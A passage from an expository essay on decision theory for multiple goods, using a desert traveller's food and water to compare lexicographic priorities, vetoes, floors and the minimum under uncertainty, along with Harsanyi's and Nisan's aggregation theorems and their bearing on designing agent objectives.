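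Fishburn's definition covers not only priorities but also majority rule, which prefers whichever option is better on more goods and likewise ignores the size of each advantage. Majority rule can produce a cycle of preferences. With amounts of food, water and firewood listed in that order, (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3) on food and water, (2, 1, 3) beats (1, 3, 2) on food and firewood, and (1, 3, 2) beats (3, 2, 1) on water and firewood.

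Fishburn proved that if we rule out such circles, require indifference to carry over from one comparison to the next, and every good has at least three levels, the only noncompensatory rankings left are lexicographic. For a proof with two goods, let food and water each come in amounts of 1, 2 and 3, and write (2, 3) for 2 of food and 3 of water. Suppose an advantage in food and an advantage in water cancelled out. Then (2, 3) would tie with (3, 1), and (3, 1) would tie with (1, 2). So (2, 3) would tie with (1, 2), although it has more of both goods. One of the two advantages must therefore always win, and that good has priority.

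The proof requires three levels. A school that marks each subject only as a pass or a fail can rank its pupils by how many subjects they passed. That ranking is consistent and noncompensatory, but gives no subject priority.

*Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (Denis Bouyssou, 1986), a later paper on decisions with multiple criteria, proposes four adjusted versions of the definition, which differ in how they treat goods on which the options tie. Bouyssou apparently hoped to order methods from less to more compensatory, but a reviewer judged this goal still far off.

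Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives*, found that Fishburn's definition leaves out some rules that ignore the size of advantages. In one of them, three goods have weights of 1, 1 and 2, and an option wins only if the goods favouring it outweigh those favouring the other option by more than 1. When the options tie on the heaviest good, an advantage in one lighter good is not enough to win, but advantages in both are. Fishburn's definition excludes this rule by requiring that each good can decide a comparison when all the others tie.

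### Vetoes

Another family of rules allows small losses but blocks large ones. *A consolidated approach to the axiomatization of outranking relations* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2014) describes one such method, ELECTRE I, which gives each good a weight and a veto threshold. One option outranks another, meaning that it is at least as good, if the goods on which it does at least as well carry a sufficient share of the total weight and it does not fall short on any good by more than that good's veto threshold.

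Suppose the traveller gives food 60% of the weight and water 40%, with a required share of 60%. A veto also stops a pack from outranking another if it has over 2.5 days less water than the other pack. Pack A outranks C because it has more food and only two days less water. C outranks B because it has more food and only one day less water. But A does not outrank B, because it has three days less water, and B does not outrank A, because water carries only 40% of the weight. The traveller therefore has no ranking between A and B, even though A is at least as good as C and C is at least as good as B.

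Bouyssou and Pirlot regard such gaps as unavoidable in these methods and connect them with Arrow's theorem. Analysts usually add a second stage that turns the comparisons into a ranking or a shortlist.

An agent that makes one exchange after another faces a further danger. The veto limits how much water the traveller can lose in a single comparison, but not in total. Starting from (1, 10), the traveller could move to (2, 8), then (3, 6), (4, 4), (5, 2) and finally (6, 0). Each pack outranks the one before, so without a floor to stop the sequence, the traveller ends with no water.

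### Putting one good first

Under lexicographic priority, the lower-priority good matters only when the options tie exactly on the higher-priority one. If the traveller ranks water above food and measures water to the nearest millilitre, exact ties are rare, so food almost never affects the choice.

Small differences in water could be treated as ties, but Bouyssou and Pirlot note that thresholds of this kind can make lexicographic preferences circular. If gaps of less than half a day don't count, (2, 4.6) beats (1, 5) on food, and (3, 4.2) beats (2, 4.6) on food, but (1, 5) beats (3, 4.2) on water. Rounding water to whole days avoids the circle, but a tiny difference in water can then outweigh any difference in food if it changes the rounded value.

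If both amounts can be any real number, no aggregation function reproduces a lexicographic ranking. In *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, Rizza (2015) credits the example to the economist Gérard Debreu. Dean proves the result in a few lines in *Utility Maximization 2*. The proof works like the one for leximin, except that it compares packs with one and two days of food at every possible amount of water.

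Rizza shows that a score does exist if we allow infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. If ε is one of them, water + ε × food ranks packs correctly, because ε times any ordinary amount of food is smaller than any ordinary difference in water. Software doesn't need infinitesimals, since it can compare the water first and compare the food only if the water is equal.

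An ordinary score is enough if water comes only in whole days. One that works is

water + food/(1 + food).

The part for food is always less than 1, so it can never make up for a whole day of water. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers a similar device for the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death. If the first headache counts for 1, the next for a half, the next for a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, so a death that counts for 2 is worse than any number of headaches. Smith objects that this gives different people's headaches different values. The objection has less force for food, because the fiftieth day's supply may really be worth less to the traveller than the first.

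### When the higher good is at risk

The bounded score and true priority rank all packs with whole days of water the same way, but they rank some gambles differently. Suppose the traveller can have (1, 5) for certain, or a lottery that gives (12, 5) with probability α and (12, 4) otherwise. The lottery gives an average of 4 + α days of water, so a traveller who puts average water first prefers the certain pack whenever α is less than 1, and the lottery when α is 1. Even if the chance of losing a day of water is one in a billion, this traveller gives up eleven days of food to avoid it.

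Putting water first breaks the continuity axiom, one of the standard conditions for choosing by the average of a single score. The axiom says that if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, some lottery between p and r is as good as q. No such lottery exists for a traveller who puts water first, because they prefer the certain pack whenever α is below 1 and the lottery when α is 1. Under the bounded score, the certain pack scores 5.5 and the lottery averages 4.92 + α, so the two are equally good when α is about 0.58. A traveller using that score would accept up to about a 42% chance of losing a day of water in return for the extra food.

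The main objection to strict priorities is that they are sensitive to tiny chances. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, applies this objection to Parfit's suggestion that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is worse than losing any amount of lesser goods. A donor might have to choose between relieving poverty and funding an art school. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all charity should go to art, since almost anyone has some chance of producing one with enough training. If only certainty counts, the priority never applies, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece.

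With a threshold between these extremes, the right choice can depend on whether we count two gifts as one decision or two. Huemer describes two artists who each need $10,000 to continue working. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of a masterpiece and each artist has a 9% chance. Considered separately, neither gift reaches the threshold, so the money should go to the poor both times. But if the chances are independent, the two gifts together have a 17% chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should fund both artists.

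An agent that requires a minimum probability of safety at each step has the same problem. If each of fifty independent steps has a 99% chance of leaving the traveller with enough water, the chance of having enough throughout is only about 60%, so the requirement has to cover the whole journey.

Smith defends a more careful version of priority. He imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, 1% and one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the patient. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs are infinitely bad on average, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. Keeping a separate number for each level of priority solves this, because the doctor can then compare the risks of death.

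Smith would ignore risks that are small enough, to avoid giving up everything for negligible ones. He takes both ideas from Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), which argues that theories with strict priorities can give acceptable guidance in risky situations. Smith accepts that ignoring small probabilities could undermine the whole framework, and proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the bad outcome would be.

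### Priorities over many steps

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, ask what kind of reward an artificial agent needs if its designer wants strict priorities. They work with Markov decision processes, in which the agent acts repeatedly and each action determines the probabilities of the next situation. They keep the usual axioms except continuity, and add memorylessness, the assumption that past events do not change the agent's preferences about the future, except when an event makes the future irrelevant.

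These conditions hold exactly when the agent's rewards can be lists of numbers that it compares in order of priority. With two levels, the value of an event followed by a future with values u₁ and u₂ has the form

(r₁ + γ₁u₁, r₂ + cu₁ + γ₂u₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the event's own rewards, γ₁ and γ₂ are the weights on the future, and c is any number. The lower-priority value may depend on the higher-priority one, but never the reverse.

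Under a further axiom, Safety First, one outcome is so bad that the agent prefers any safe prospect to one with any chance of it. The agent then needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if it does. In one illustration, leaving certain squares of a grid carries a 10% risk. The agent gives up a high reward from one square because the route to it is riskier, but heads for the reward from another square where the routes are equally safe.

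The axiom treats everything classed as unsafe as equally bad. If the designer put both a minor breach and a catastrophe in that class, an agent built on the axiom would be indifferent between a 1% chance of one and a 1% chance of the other.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if the weights on the future are below 1, a finite problem always has a fixed plan that is best from every starting point and doesn't need to choose actions at random. Floors on averages don't guarantee such a plan, because they break the independence axiom as well as continuity. Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which is better.

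Suppose the traveller wants the most food on average, subject to at least four days of water on average. Pack A fails the requirement, so B is better. An equal mixture of A and a pack of (1, 10) averages (6.5, 6), while an equal mixture of B and the same pack averages (3, 7.5). Both mixtures meet the requirement, so the one with A is better because it has more food.

If the shop had only A and B, this traveller would do best to choose at random, taking A a third of the time. That gives an average of four days of water and 7.3 days of food, while always taking B gives five days of food. But on a third of journeys the traveller has only two days of water. A designer who wants at least four days of water on every journey has to put the floor on each outcome.

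Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priorities suit only goods that the agent must not trade off, which may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Arithmetic supports the last point. If plans that differ in their chance of an unsafe outcome always differ by at least a tenth of a percentage point, and their expected rewards never differ by more than 50, a penalty of more than 50,000 for an unsafe outcome always puts safety first. The same penalty can fail in a new environment where the differences in safety are smaller.

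### What a floor costs

Suppose the traveller has 60 coins to spend before setting out. A day of food costs one coin, but water gets more expensive as the traveller buys more, so w days of water cost w² coins. That leaves enough for 60 − w² days of food. If the floor is k days of water, the traveller buys exactly k, because buying more would mean less food.

Raising the floor slightly reduces the food at a rate of 2k days per extra day of water, since the derivative of 60 − k² is −2k. This rate is the shadow price of the floor, the amount of the other good lost per unit increase in the requirement. With a floor of four days, the traveller has 44 days of food and the shadow price is 8 days of food per day of water.

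A weighted sum would have led to the same purchase. If a day of water counts as eight days of food, the score is 60 − w² + 8w, which is highest when w is 4. The two rules lead to different purchases when water becomes more expensive. Each entry in the table gives days of food, then days of water.

| Cost of w days of water | Food + 8 × water | At least 4 days of water | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
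| w² | (44, 4) | (44, 4) | (7.3, 7.3) |
| 3w² | (54.7, 1.3) | (12, 4) | (4.3, 4.3) |
| 5w² | (56.8, 0.8) | impossible | (3.4, 3.4) |

When the cost triples, the shadow price of the floor rises to 24. The traveller who adds the goods buys less water, while the traveller with the floor still buys enough to meet it, because that traveller's objective doesn't include the price. At a cost of 3.75w², four days of water use up all 60 coins, and the traveller with the floor sets out with no food.

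Designers can still calculate a floor's shadow price and ask whether they would accept that trade-off. If the shadow price is very high, either the good is worth that much or the floor is too high. A floor that the agent would meet anyway has a shadow price of zero. Among the three packs, for instance, raising the floor from one day of water to two requires no sacrifice of other goods, because A already holds two.

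Replacing the floor with a penalty limits how much food the traveller gives up for each extra day of water. Suppose the traveller maximises days of food minus 20 for each day of water below four. At the original exchange rate, the traveller still gets four days of water, because the shadow price of 8 is below 20. If water takes three times as much food to get, the traveller stops at 3.3 days of water and keeps 26.7 days of food. But enough food can now make up for any shortage of water, and 80 extra days of food make up for having no water.

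Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the same choice with a route past a dangerous area. An agent with a penalty for exposure to danger cuts through part of the area to shorten the trip, while an agent that puts safety first, or has a floor that allows no exposure, goes around it.

### At the floor and below it

With a floor of four days of water, the traveller prefers (1, 4) to (1000, 3.99). Above the floor, more water adds no value, so the same traveller prefers (8.1, 4) to (8, 10). The value of extra water drops from unlimited to zero at a single point. Few people value things this way when the right amount is uncertain, as it usually is. The sudden drop can also make a learning agent stall near the threshold.

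An agent that gives up food for water will stop exactly at the floor. If its measurements are as likely to be too high as too low, it will fall below the floor about half the time. Setting the floor half a day higher gives a margin for error and, under the original w² formula, takes about four days of food.

A floor gives the agent no way to choose when no option meets it. At a cost of 5w², for example, the traveller cannot afford four days of water, so no option satisfies the rule "most food with at least four days of water". The designer can fix this by ranking options by min(water, 4) and breaking ties by food. The traveller then chooses as before if four days of water are affordable, and otherwise buys as much water as possible, though this may again leave no money for food.

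With floors on several goods, the agent also needs to know which to miss. Suppose the traveller needs six days of food and five of water. None of the packs has both. Giving water priority leads to B, which is a day short of food, and giving food priority leads to C, which is a day short of water. Without a priority, the traveller can divide each amount by its floor and maximise

min(food/6, water/5, 1).

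The packs then score 0.4 for A, 0.83 for B and 0.8 for C, so the traveller takes B. This works like the strict minimum, but only until both needs are met. Every pack that meets both needs scores 1, and the designer can break ties between such packs with a sum. If someone needs five units each of food and music, (6, 6) and (5, 1000) both meet the floors, and (5, 1000) wins the tie because its sum is larger. Under the strict minimum, (6, 6) would win because it has one more unit of food.

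## Applying the minimum when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose an agent must choose between (4, 4) for certain and a coin toss that gives (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. To apply the minimum, the agent has to average over the outcomes and take the minimum over the goods, and its choice depends on which it does first.

Suppose an agent must choose between a certain four units of each of two goods, written (4, 4), and a fair coin toss that gives (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. If the agent takes the minimum first, heads and tails both score 0, so the toss has an average score, or expected minimum, of 0. The agent therefore chooses (4, 4), which scores 4. If the agent averages first, the toss gives five of each good on average, so its score, the minimum of expectations, is 5 and the agent chooses the toss.

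The expected minimum and the minimum of expectations differ because they treat gaps between the goods differently. As with Kauppinen's penalty for imbalance, the smaller of two amounts is half their sum minus half the gap between them. The expected minimum therefore subtracts half the average gap. The gap is 10 on both heads and tails, so the expected minimum is 5 − 5 = 0. The minimum of expectations subtracts half the gap between the averages. That gap is zero because a surplus of food on heads cancels a surplus of water on tails, so the minimum of expectations is 5 − 0 = 5. The minimum of expectations is never lower than the expected minimum, and the two are equal when the same good is scarce in every outcome.

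For a traveller about to cross a desert, the expected minimum is the better objective, because an average of five days of water doesn't help someone who has none.

### Goods that rise and fall together

Suppose the traveller's ten days of food and ten days of water have to come by sea, and each ship independently has a 10% chance of sinking. If both supplies travel on one ship, both arrive with probability 90%, and the expected minimum is 9 days. If they travel on separate ships, both arrive with probability 81%, and the expected minimum is 8.1 days. The minimum of expectations is 9 days either way, because each supply has a 90% chance of arriving.

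An agent that maximises the expected minimum therefore puts everything on one ship. That makes sense for food and water, since one is no use without the other. It makes little sense for a library's books and a museum's paintings. One ship loses both collections 10% of the time, while separate ships lose both only 1% of the time, and most people would be glad to save one of them. An agent with this objective will look for ways to make its goods survive or be lost together, so the designer should ask whether losing both at once is really better than losing each at a different time.

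The number of tosses considered together also matters. If the traveller can store the winnings, surpluses of food and water tend to cancel out over many tosses. With two tosses, the expected minimum of the total is 5, against 8 from taking (4, 4) twice. Tossing gives the higher expected minimum once there are sixteen tosses, and with a hundred it gives about 460, against 400. An agent that scores each toss separately would still refuse all hundred, and would almost always end up with less of both goods.

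### Changing one's mind after the coin lands

The usual standard for consistent choice under uncertainty is a set of axioms due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four. An agent must be able to compare any two prospects (sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities), and its preferences must be transitive. They must also satisfy continuity, which strict priorities violate, and independence, which requires that mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change the preference between them. Floors on averages violate independence because such mixing can reverse that preference.

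Ranking prospects by their expected minimum satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Write V(A) for the average of the minimum under prospect A. Since V(A) is a single number, the agent can compare any two prospects, and its preferences are transitive. If the agent gets A with probability p and C otherwise, the average is pV(A) + (1 − p)V(C). Replacing A with a better prospect B raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so independence holds. Continuity holds because a small change in p changes the total only slightly.

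The same proof works for the average of any score, so these axioms are compatible with both the sum and the minimum, and with different attitudes to risk. The minimum and its square rank sure bundles identically but can rank gambles differently. A sure (4, 4) beats an even chance of (6, 6) or (1, 1) on the expected minimum, by 4 to 3.5, but loses on the expected square of the minimum, by 16 to 18.5. A designer who chooses the plain minimum is assuming that going from 1 to 2 of both goods matters as much as going from 5 to 6.

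The minimum of expectations violates the independence axiom. It ranks a sure (4, 4) above a sure (10, 0), because their minimums are 4 and 0. Giving each option an even chance of being replaced by (0, 10) reverses the ranking, because the first then averages (2, 7) and scores 2, while the second averages (5, 5) and scores 5.

This can leave the agent worse off. Suppose it holds (4, 4) and swaps it for the toss, raising its score from 4 to 5. The coin lands heads, and the agent now holds (10, 0), which scores 0. If a trader offers (3, 3) in exchange, the agent accepts, and it would have done the same on tails. Each trade raised its score when it was made, but whichever way the coin landed, the agent would have gone from (4, 4) to (3, 3).

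An agent that foresees the later swap can avoid it in two ways. It can treat the toss as worth (3, 3) and keep its (4, 4), which means abandoning its preference for the toss. Or it can bind itself in advance to refuse the trader, which is consistent but leaves the traveller with ten of one good and none of the other, and so without food or without water.

The case for the minimum of expectations is stronger when each number is for a different person. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines six people who all want the last, indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fairer than handing the slice to one of them, even though only one person gets it either way. Someone who prefers the roll to each of its possible results violates independence, but has a reason to, because the roll gives everyone a chance. This reason doesn't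 apply when the numbers are for goods such as food and water, which can't benefit from having had a chance.

### Harsanyi's theorem, with goods in place of people

Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument that an agent facing uncertainty should maximise a sum. In its original form, it concerns a planner who evaluates prospects for several people. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it, the theorem has two premises. The first is that the planner and each person satisfy the four axioms. The second, which they call Ex-Ante Pareto because it applies before anyone knows the outcome, is that a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Together, these premises imply that the planner must maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

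For goods, the premises become:

1. The agent ranks prospects by the average of some score V(x, y).
2. If one prospect gives at least as much of each good on average as another, it is at least as good, and it is better if it also gives more of some good.

Set V(0, 0) = 0 and compare two coin tosses. The first gives (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails. Both give x/2 of the first good and y/2 of the second on average, so by premise 2 they are equally good. By premise 1 their average scores are therefore equal, which means

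V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

Each term is also proportional to the amount. Suppose amounts run from 0 to 10. A sure (x, 0) then has the same averages as a gamble that gives (10, 0) with probability x/10 and nothing otherwise, so V(x, 0) is x/10 times V(10, 0). The same holds for the second good, so V has the form ax + by.

The main step in the proof is comparing the two tosses. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, a planner divides fruit between Ann and Bob, and under the premise it does not matter whether they get their favourite fruit together or at each other's expense. The table gives the average scores of a sure bundle and two such tosses under four rules.

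| Rule | Sure (4, 4) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (10, 10) or (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected minimum | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Minimum of expectations | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The expected minimum satisfies premise 1 and breaks premise 2, since it distinguishes the two tosses and rejects one that gives more of both goods on average than (4, 4). The minimum of expectations never ranks a prospect below another that gives less of both goods on average, but it breaks premise 1 because it violates independence. (It also fails the last clause of premise 2, as any strict minimum does, because extra surplus adds nothing.)

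The sum of square roots breaks premise 2 as written, but Harsanyi's proof still works with a modified premise. If we compare prospects by the average square root of each good instead of the average amount, the same proof leads to a√x + b√y. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the corresponding point about people. The theorem ties the right attitude to risk within a life to the right attitude to inequality between lives, and Amartya Sen was right that adding wellbeing itself requires a further assumption. So a designer who wants an agent to refuse the first toss doesn't need a minimum, only an agent that is cautious about each good taken alone. Such an agent is still indifferent between the two tosses, which would be a mistake if the goods were food and water.

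Premise 2 is also easier to defend for people than for goods. When a planner violates it, everyone affected can object that they expected to do better under the other option. That defence isn't available for goods such as food and water, so for them the premise has to rest on the claim that each good matters separately, which is the point in dispute.

### No middle way between the two orders

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) show in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* that an agent cannot escape Harsanyi's conclusion by giving up expected utility while keeping a weaker form of both premises. The weaker premises concern a table with a row for each way the world might turn out and a column for each good. One is that putting a better bundle in any row improves the whole table, and the other is that putting a better set of chances in any column improves it. If both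 hold, if any increase in any cell is an improvement, and if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, the agent must be adding up a separate value for every cell.

The theorem does not apply to the strict minimum, because the strict minimum does not rise when a surplus good increases. The log-sum-exp form of the smooth minimum rises with every increase in any good, so the theorem applies to it. A designer who uses that form can score each outcome and then average the scores, or average each good across outcomes and then score the averages, but no adjustment will preserve both conditions.

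Li and colleagues trace several old disputes to this choice. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that tossing a coin for a benefit is fairer than giving it to one person outright. Accepting this means giving up the condition on rows. John Broome objected that a toss in which two people win or lose together may be better than one in which exactly one of them wins, which means giving up the condition on columns. Li and colleagues find Broome's position more plausible, other things being equal, because only one row happens, so what would have happened in another row cannot physically affect it. Goods in the same row occur together and can affect each other's value. This favours the expected minimum over the minimum of expectations, although the argument is about plausibility and allows exceptions.

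A decision maker who breaks Harsanyi's premise only slightly must also stay close to adding. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision maker who satisfies the axioms but sometimes prefers an option that is no better for anyone, by at most ε on the decision maker's own scale. Nascimento proves that the decision maker's score is always within ε/2 of some weighted sum plus a constant.

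With amounts from 0 to 10, the expected minimum breaks the premise by as much as ε = 5, since it gives 5 to a certain (5, 5) and 0 to a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). By the theorem, some weighted sum is then within 2.5 of the minimum, for example (x + y)/2 − 2.5. If the designer instead uses the sum plus a tenth of the minimum, ε is only 0.5, but the objective is also close to a plain sum.

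### The fungibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent already maximises the average of some score. In *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post, Nisan (2013) tries to show why someone with several values and no single score should adopt one. Nisan credits the theorem to Stuart Armstrong. Goods are fungible if the agent will exchange one for another at a set rate, and the theorem provides such rates.

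A policy specifies what the agent will do after anything it might observe. Each policy gives some average amount of each good. The agent can always choose between two policies at random, so the achievable combinations of averages form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable combinations is also achievable. A policy is a Pareto optimum if no other policy gives more of one good on average without giving less of another. The theorem is that every Pareto optimum maximises some weighted sum of the averages, with no negative weights.

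With two goods, the proof is a picture. *Proof of fungibility theorem* gives the details for any finite number.

1. Plot each policy as a point, with the average of the first good across and the average of the second upwards. Call the chosen Pareto optimum p.
2. Every point above and to the right of p is better in both goods, so no available policy lies there.
3. The available points and that better region are both convex and do not overlap. A straight line through p therefore separates them. Call it ax + by = c, with the better region on the side where ax + by is larger.
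4. Neither a nor b can be negative. If a were negative, moving far enough to the right would reduce ax + by below c while staying in the better region.
5. Every available policy lies on or below the line, so none has a larger value of ax + by than p.

Whether a weighted sum can select every Pareto optimum may depend on whether the agent can randomise. Suppose the agent can choose (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), but cannot randomise. Then (4, 4) is a Pareto optimum, but no weighted sum selects it, because ten of the more heavily weighted good always score more than four of each. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the first two options, it gets (5, 5) on average, and (4, 4) is no longer a Pareto optimum. But the coin toss is an improvement only if an average of (5, 5) is better than a certain (4, 4). An agent that maximises the expected minimum prefers (4, 4), because the coin toss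 always leaves it with none of one good.

Even if we accept the averages, the weights may not reproduce the choice. In this example the weights have to be equal, so the sum is 10 for the fair toss, a sure (10, 0) and a sure (0, 10). If an agent picked the toss to balance the averages and then handed its weights to a machine, the machine might choose the sure (10, 0).

A Pareto optimum also isn't necessarily a good option. One commenter on Nisan's post compares three options, each scored on ten values. The first gives 100 of one value and none of the others. The second gives 99.99 of that value and 50 of each of the others, and the third gives 99.98 of it and 45 of each of the others. The first is a Pareto optimum and the third is not, because the second beats the third on every value, but the commenter prefers a method that picks the third to one that picks the first. A supporter of weighted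 sums can agree and choose weights that rank the third above the first, but the theorem doesn't help them choose those weights.

*On expected utility* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses the same geometry with possible worlds in place of goods, and the weights act as probabilities. A farmer who plants apples will get ten apples if the farm is normal and none if it is a strange farm where the crops are reversed. Planting carrots yields five apples on the strange farm and none on the normal one. A farmer who is 99% sure that the farm is normal should expect 9.9 apples from planting apples and 0.05 from planting carrots. Planting carrots is still Pareto optimal, since no other option does as well on the strange farm. Carlsmith points out that the theorem shows we can describe the farmer as maximising an average under some probabilities, which need not be the farmer's own.

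### Weights that depend on the options

In a comment on Nisan's post, Wei Dai objected that the weights can change with the options. If an agent always chooses a Pareto optimum, then for each set of options some weights produce its choice. But the same weights may not work for every set of options, and an agent that maximises a weighted sum has to use the same weights for all of them.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 12 to spend on goods x and y, and wants to maximise the smaller of the two quantities. When both goods cost 1 per unit, it buys (6, 6). When x costs 2 and y costs 1, it buys (4, 4). The table compares these purchases with those made under two weighted sums.

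| Prices of x and y | Strict minimum | x + y | 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (6, 6) | any split of the budget | (12, 0) |
| 2 and 1 | (4, 4) | (0, 12) | any split of the budget |

The weights must be equal for (6, 6) to be a best choice at equal prices, and x must have twice the weight of y for (4, 4) to be a best choice when x costs twice as much as y. Because the weights have to follow the prices, an imitator would have to start valuing x twice as much just because its price had doubled. Even then, it would be indifferent between the balanced bundle and spending everything on one good.

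Nisan replied that the agent should consider all the situations it might face and choose one policy for all of them. Suppose the two sets of prices are equally likely. Buying (6, 6) at equal prices and (4, 4) when x costs double gives (5, 5) on average. Buying (12, 0) and (0, 12) instead gives (6, 6), which is more of both goods. The agent that maximised the minimum each time was therefore not choosing a Pareto optimum when both situations are considered together.

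Whether the agent should change its policy depends on whether it can combine the goods from the two situations. If both sets of prices will occur in turn and the goods can be stored, the specialised policy leaves the agent with (12, 12) in total instead of (10, 10), so an agent that wanted the largest minimum over the whole period would also choose it. If only one set of prices will ever occur, the specialised policy leaves the agent with twelve of one good and none of the other. The expected minimum is then 0, against 5 for the balanced policy, even though the specialised policy gives a higher average of each good.

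The post on Harsanyi's theorem has a similar example, in which two people are equally likely to face a choice between (0, 4) and (1, 1) or a choice between (1, 1) and (4, 0). Maximising the minimum gives each person 1. Maximising the sum gives each of them 2 on average, so both would vote for it beforehand. The argument is stronger here than for food and water, because each person stands to gain from the bargain.

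Wei Dai was not satisfied with the reply, because the weights now depend on the agent's beliefs about which situations it will face. For example, an agent might choose its whole policy to maximise the minimum of expectations. If it gives equal prices a probability of 3/4, its best policy buys (8, 4) at equal prices and (0, 12) when x costs double, for averages of (6, 6). It splits its budget at equal prices, so the weights must be equal. If it has the same aim but gives equal prices a probability of only 1/4, its best policy buys (12, 0) at equal prices and about (2.7, 6.7) when x costs double, for averages of (5, 5). It now splits its budget when x costs double, so x must have double the weight.

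Nisan accepted this in an addendum. A set of weights that today looks like an improvement on everything might not have looked like one yesterday, and it isn't clear which day's beliefs the agent should use. Nisan and Wei Dai also agreed that an agent can have a policy that happens to maximise a weighted sum without calculating one.

Sen had already raised a related complaint about Harsanyi's theorem, according to Mongin (1994). He thought a proper foundation for utilitarianism should keep the weights the same when people's utilities vary independently. Harsanyi's theorem cannot guarantee this because it starts from one fixed set of utilities, so Mongin set out to prove a version that covers many sets. In Sen's case the weights might change with people's preferences, whereas in Wei Dai's they change with the options or the forecast.

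The objection also affects how useful the theorem is. If the agent must find its preferred point among the Pareto optima before it can work out the weights, it has already decided, and the weighted sum adds nothing. A commenter on the Harsanyi post compares saying that every such method reduces to a weighted sum to saying that every calculation whose answer is a whole number above 1 reduces to multiplying primes. The answer is always a product of primes, but people rarely calculate it by multiplying them.

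### What belongs on the list of values

Another commenter on Nisan's post doubts that Pareto optima are always desirable. Suppose someone's two values are the amounts of food and water they have, each counted up to 1000, and they survive for

0.001 × food + 0.001 × water + min(food, water)

days. They can take 100 of each, or 1000 of whichever one they weight more heavily. Any weighted sum of food and water favours the 1000, since the 100 of each can score at most a fifth as much. The person then survives for one day instead of just over a hundred. If chance decides which good comes in the large amount, always taking it gives an average of 500 of each, so the fatal policy is better on both values.

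One reply is that the list should contain days of life instead of food and water, which are only means to them. That reply is correct in this case, as it was for the desert traveller, but it doesn't cover goods that someone wants for their own sake and also wants together. The commenter's other example is one's own happiness and everyone else's, either of which would be worth much less without the other.

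A second reply relies on a condition in Nisan's post that a value belongs on the list only if the agent would maximise its average whenever nothing else was at stake. Someone with three units of water and no food would presumably prefer three units of food for certain to an even chance of seven or none, although the gamble averages 3.5. The amount of food therefore fails the condition.

The commenter answers with a case in which days of survival equal food multiplied by water. With exactly three units of water, each unit of food adds three days, so the person does maximise average food. The defender then has to strengthen the condition so that food must be worth maximising whenever the average amount of water is fixed, even if the actual amount varies. The multiplication case does not meet this condition. An even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0) gives 50 days on average and an even chance of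 (10, 0) or (0, 10) gives none, though both average five units of each good. The theorem holds under the stronger condition, which excludes goods whose value depends on each other. The commenter accepts the correction but is fairly sure that what people ordinarily call their values do not meet the condition.

A third participant keeps the theorem by building the dependence into the values. Let x be my happiness and y everyone else's, and replace them with

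v₁ = min(x, 10y) and v₂ = min(y, 10x).

Of the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2), the first two now give 0 on both values and the third gives 2 on both. So (2, 2) is the only Pareto optimum, and it maximises the weighted sum v₁ + v₂. A coin toss between the first two also gives 0 on both values, although it averages five units of x and five of y.

This works for the example, but it limits trade-offs much less than the strict minimum does. As long as neither amount is more than ten times the other, v₁ + v₂ equals x + y. The agent would therefore give up (2, 2) for (3.8, 0.4), which scores 4.2 instead of 4. It would also be indifferent between a sure (5, 5) and a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9). Beyond that ratio, the score is eleven times the scarcer amount, so more of the other adds nothing.

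Redefining the values can go further, to a list that contains only min(x, y). The theorem then holds trivially, and maximising the average of that value is the same as maximising the expected minimum. The theorem therefore cannot rule out maximising the expected minimum until the list of values is settled. Those who object to the theorem and those who redefine the values would both take 100 each of food and water. The objectors keep food and water on the list and reject the premise that more of each on average is always better, while the others accept that premise but deny that food and water are separate values.

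A designer can find out which description fits by asking someone to compare two coin tosses. The first gives ten of both goods or nothing, and the second gives ten of one good or ten of the other. Someone who is indifferent between them can value each good separately and add the values, with or without diminishing returns. Someone who prefers the first toss needs a score that depends on both goods jointly, such as the minimum or the product. Someone who prefers the second, as many people would for the books and the paintings, wants insurance against losing everything, and shouldn't use the expected minimum because it favours the first toss.

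## Computing the best option and training an agent to pursue it

With three packs on a shelf, an agent can find the one with the largest minimum by checking each pack. If the shop also mixes packs to order, there are infinitely many to check, but standard software handles this easily. If the amounts depend on a long series of actions, the agent may have to learn by trial and error what those actions lead to. This is harder, because agents are usually trained to maximise a sum of rewards.

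### Finding the largest minimum

The minimum has a kink where the two goods are equal, which is awkward for many methods of calculation. We can remove the kink by introducing an extra number t:

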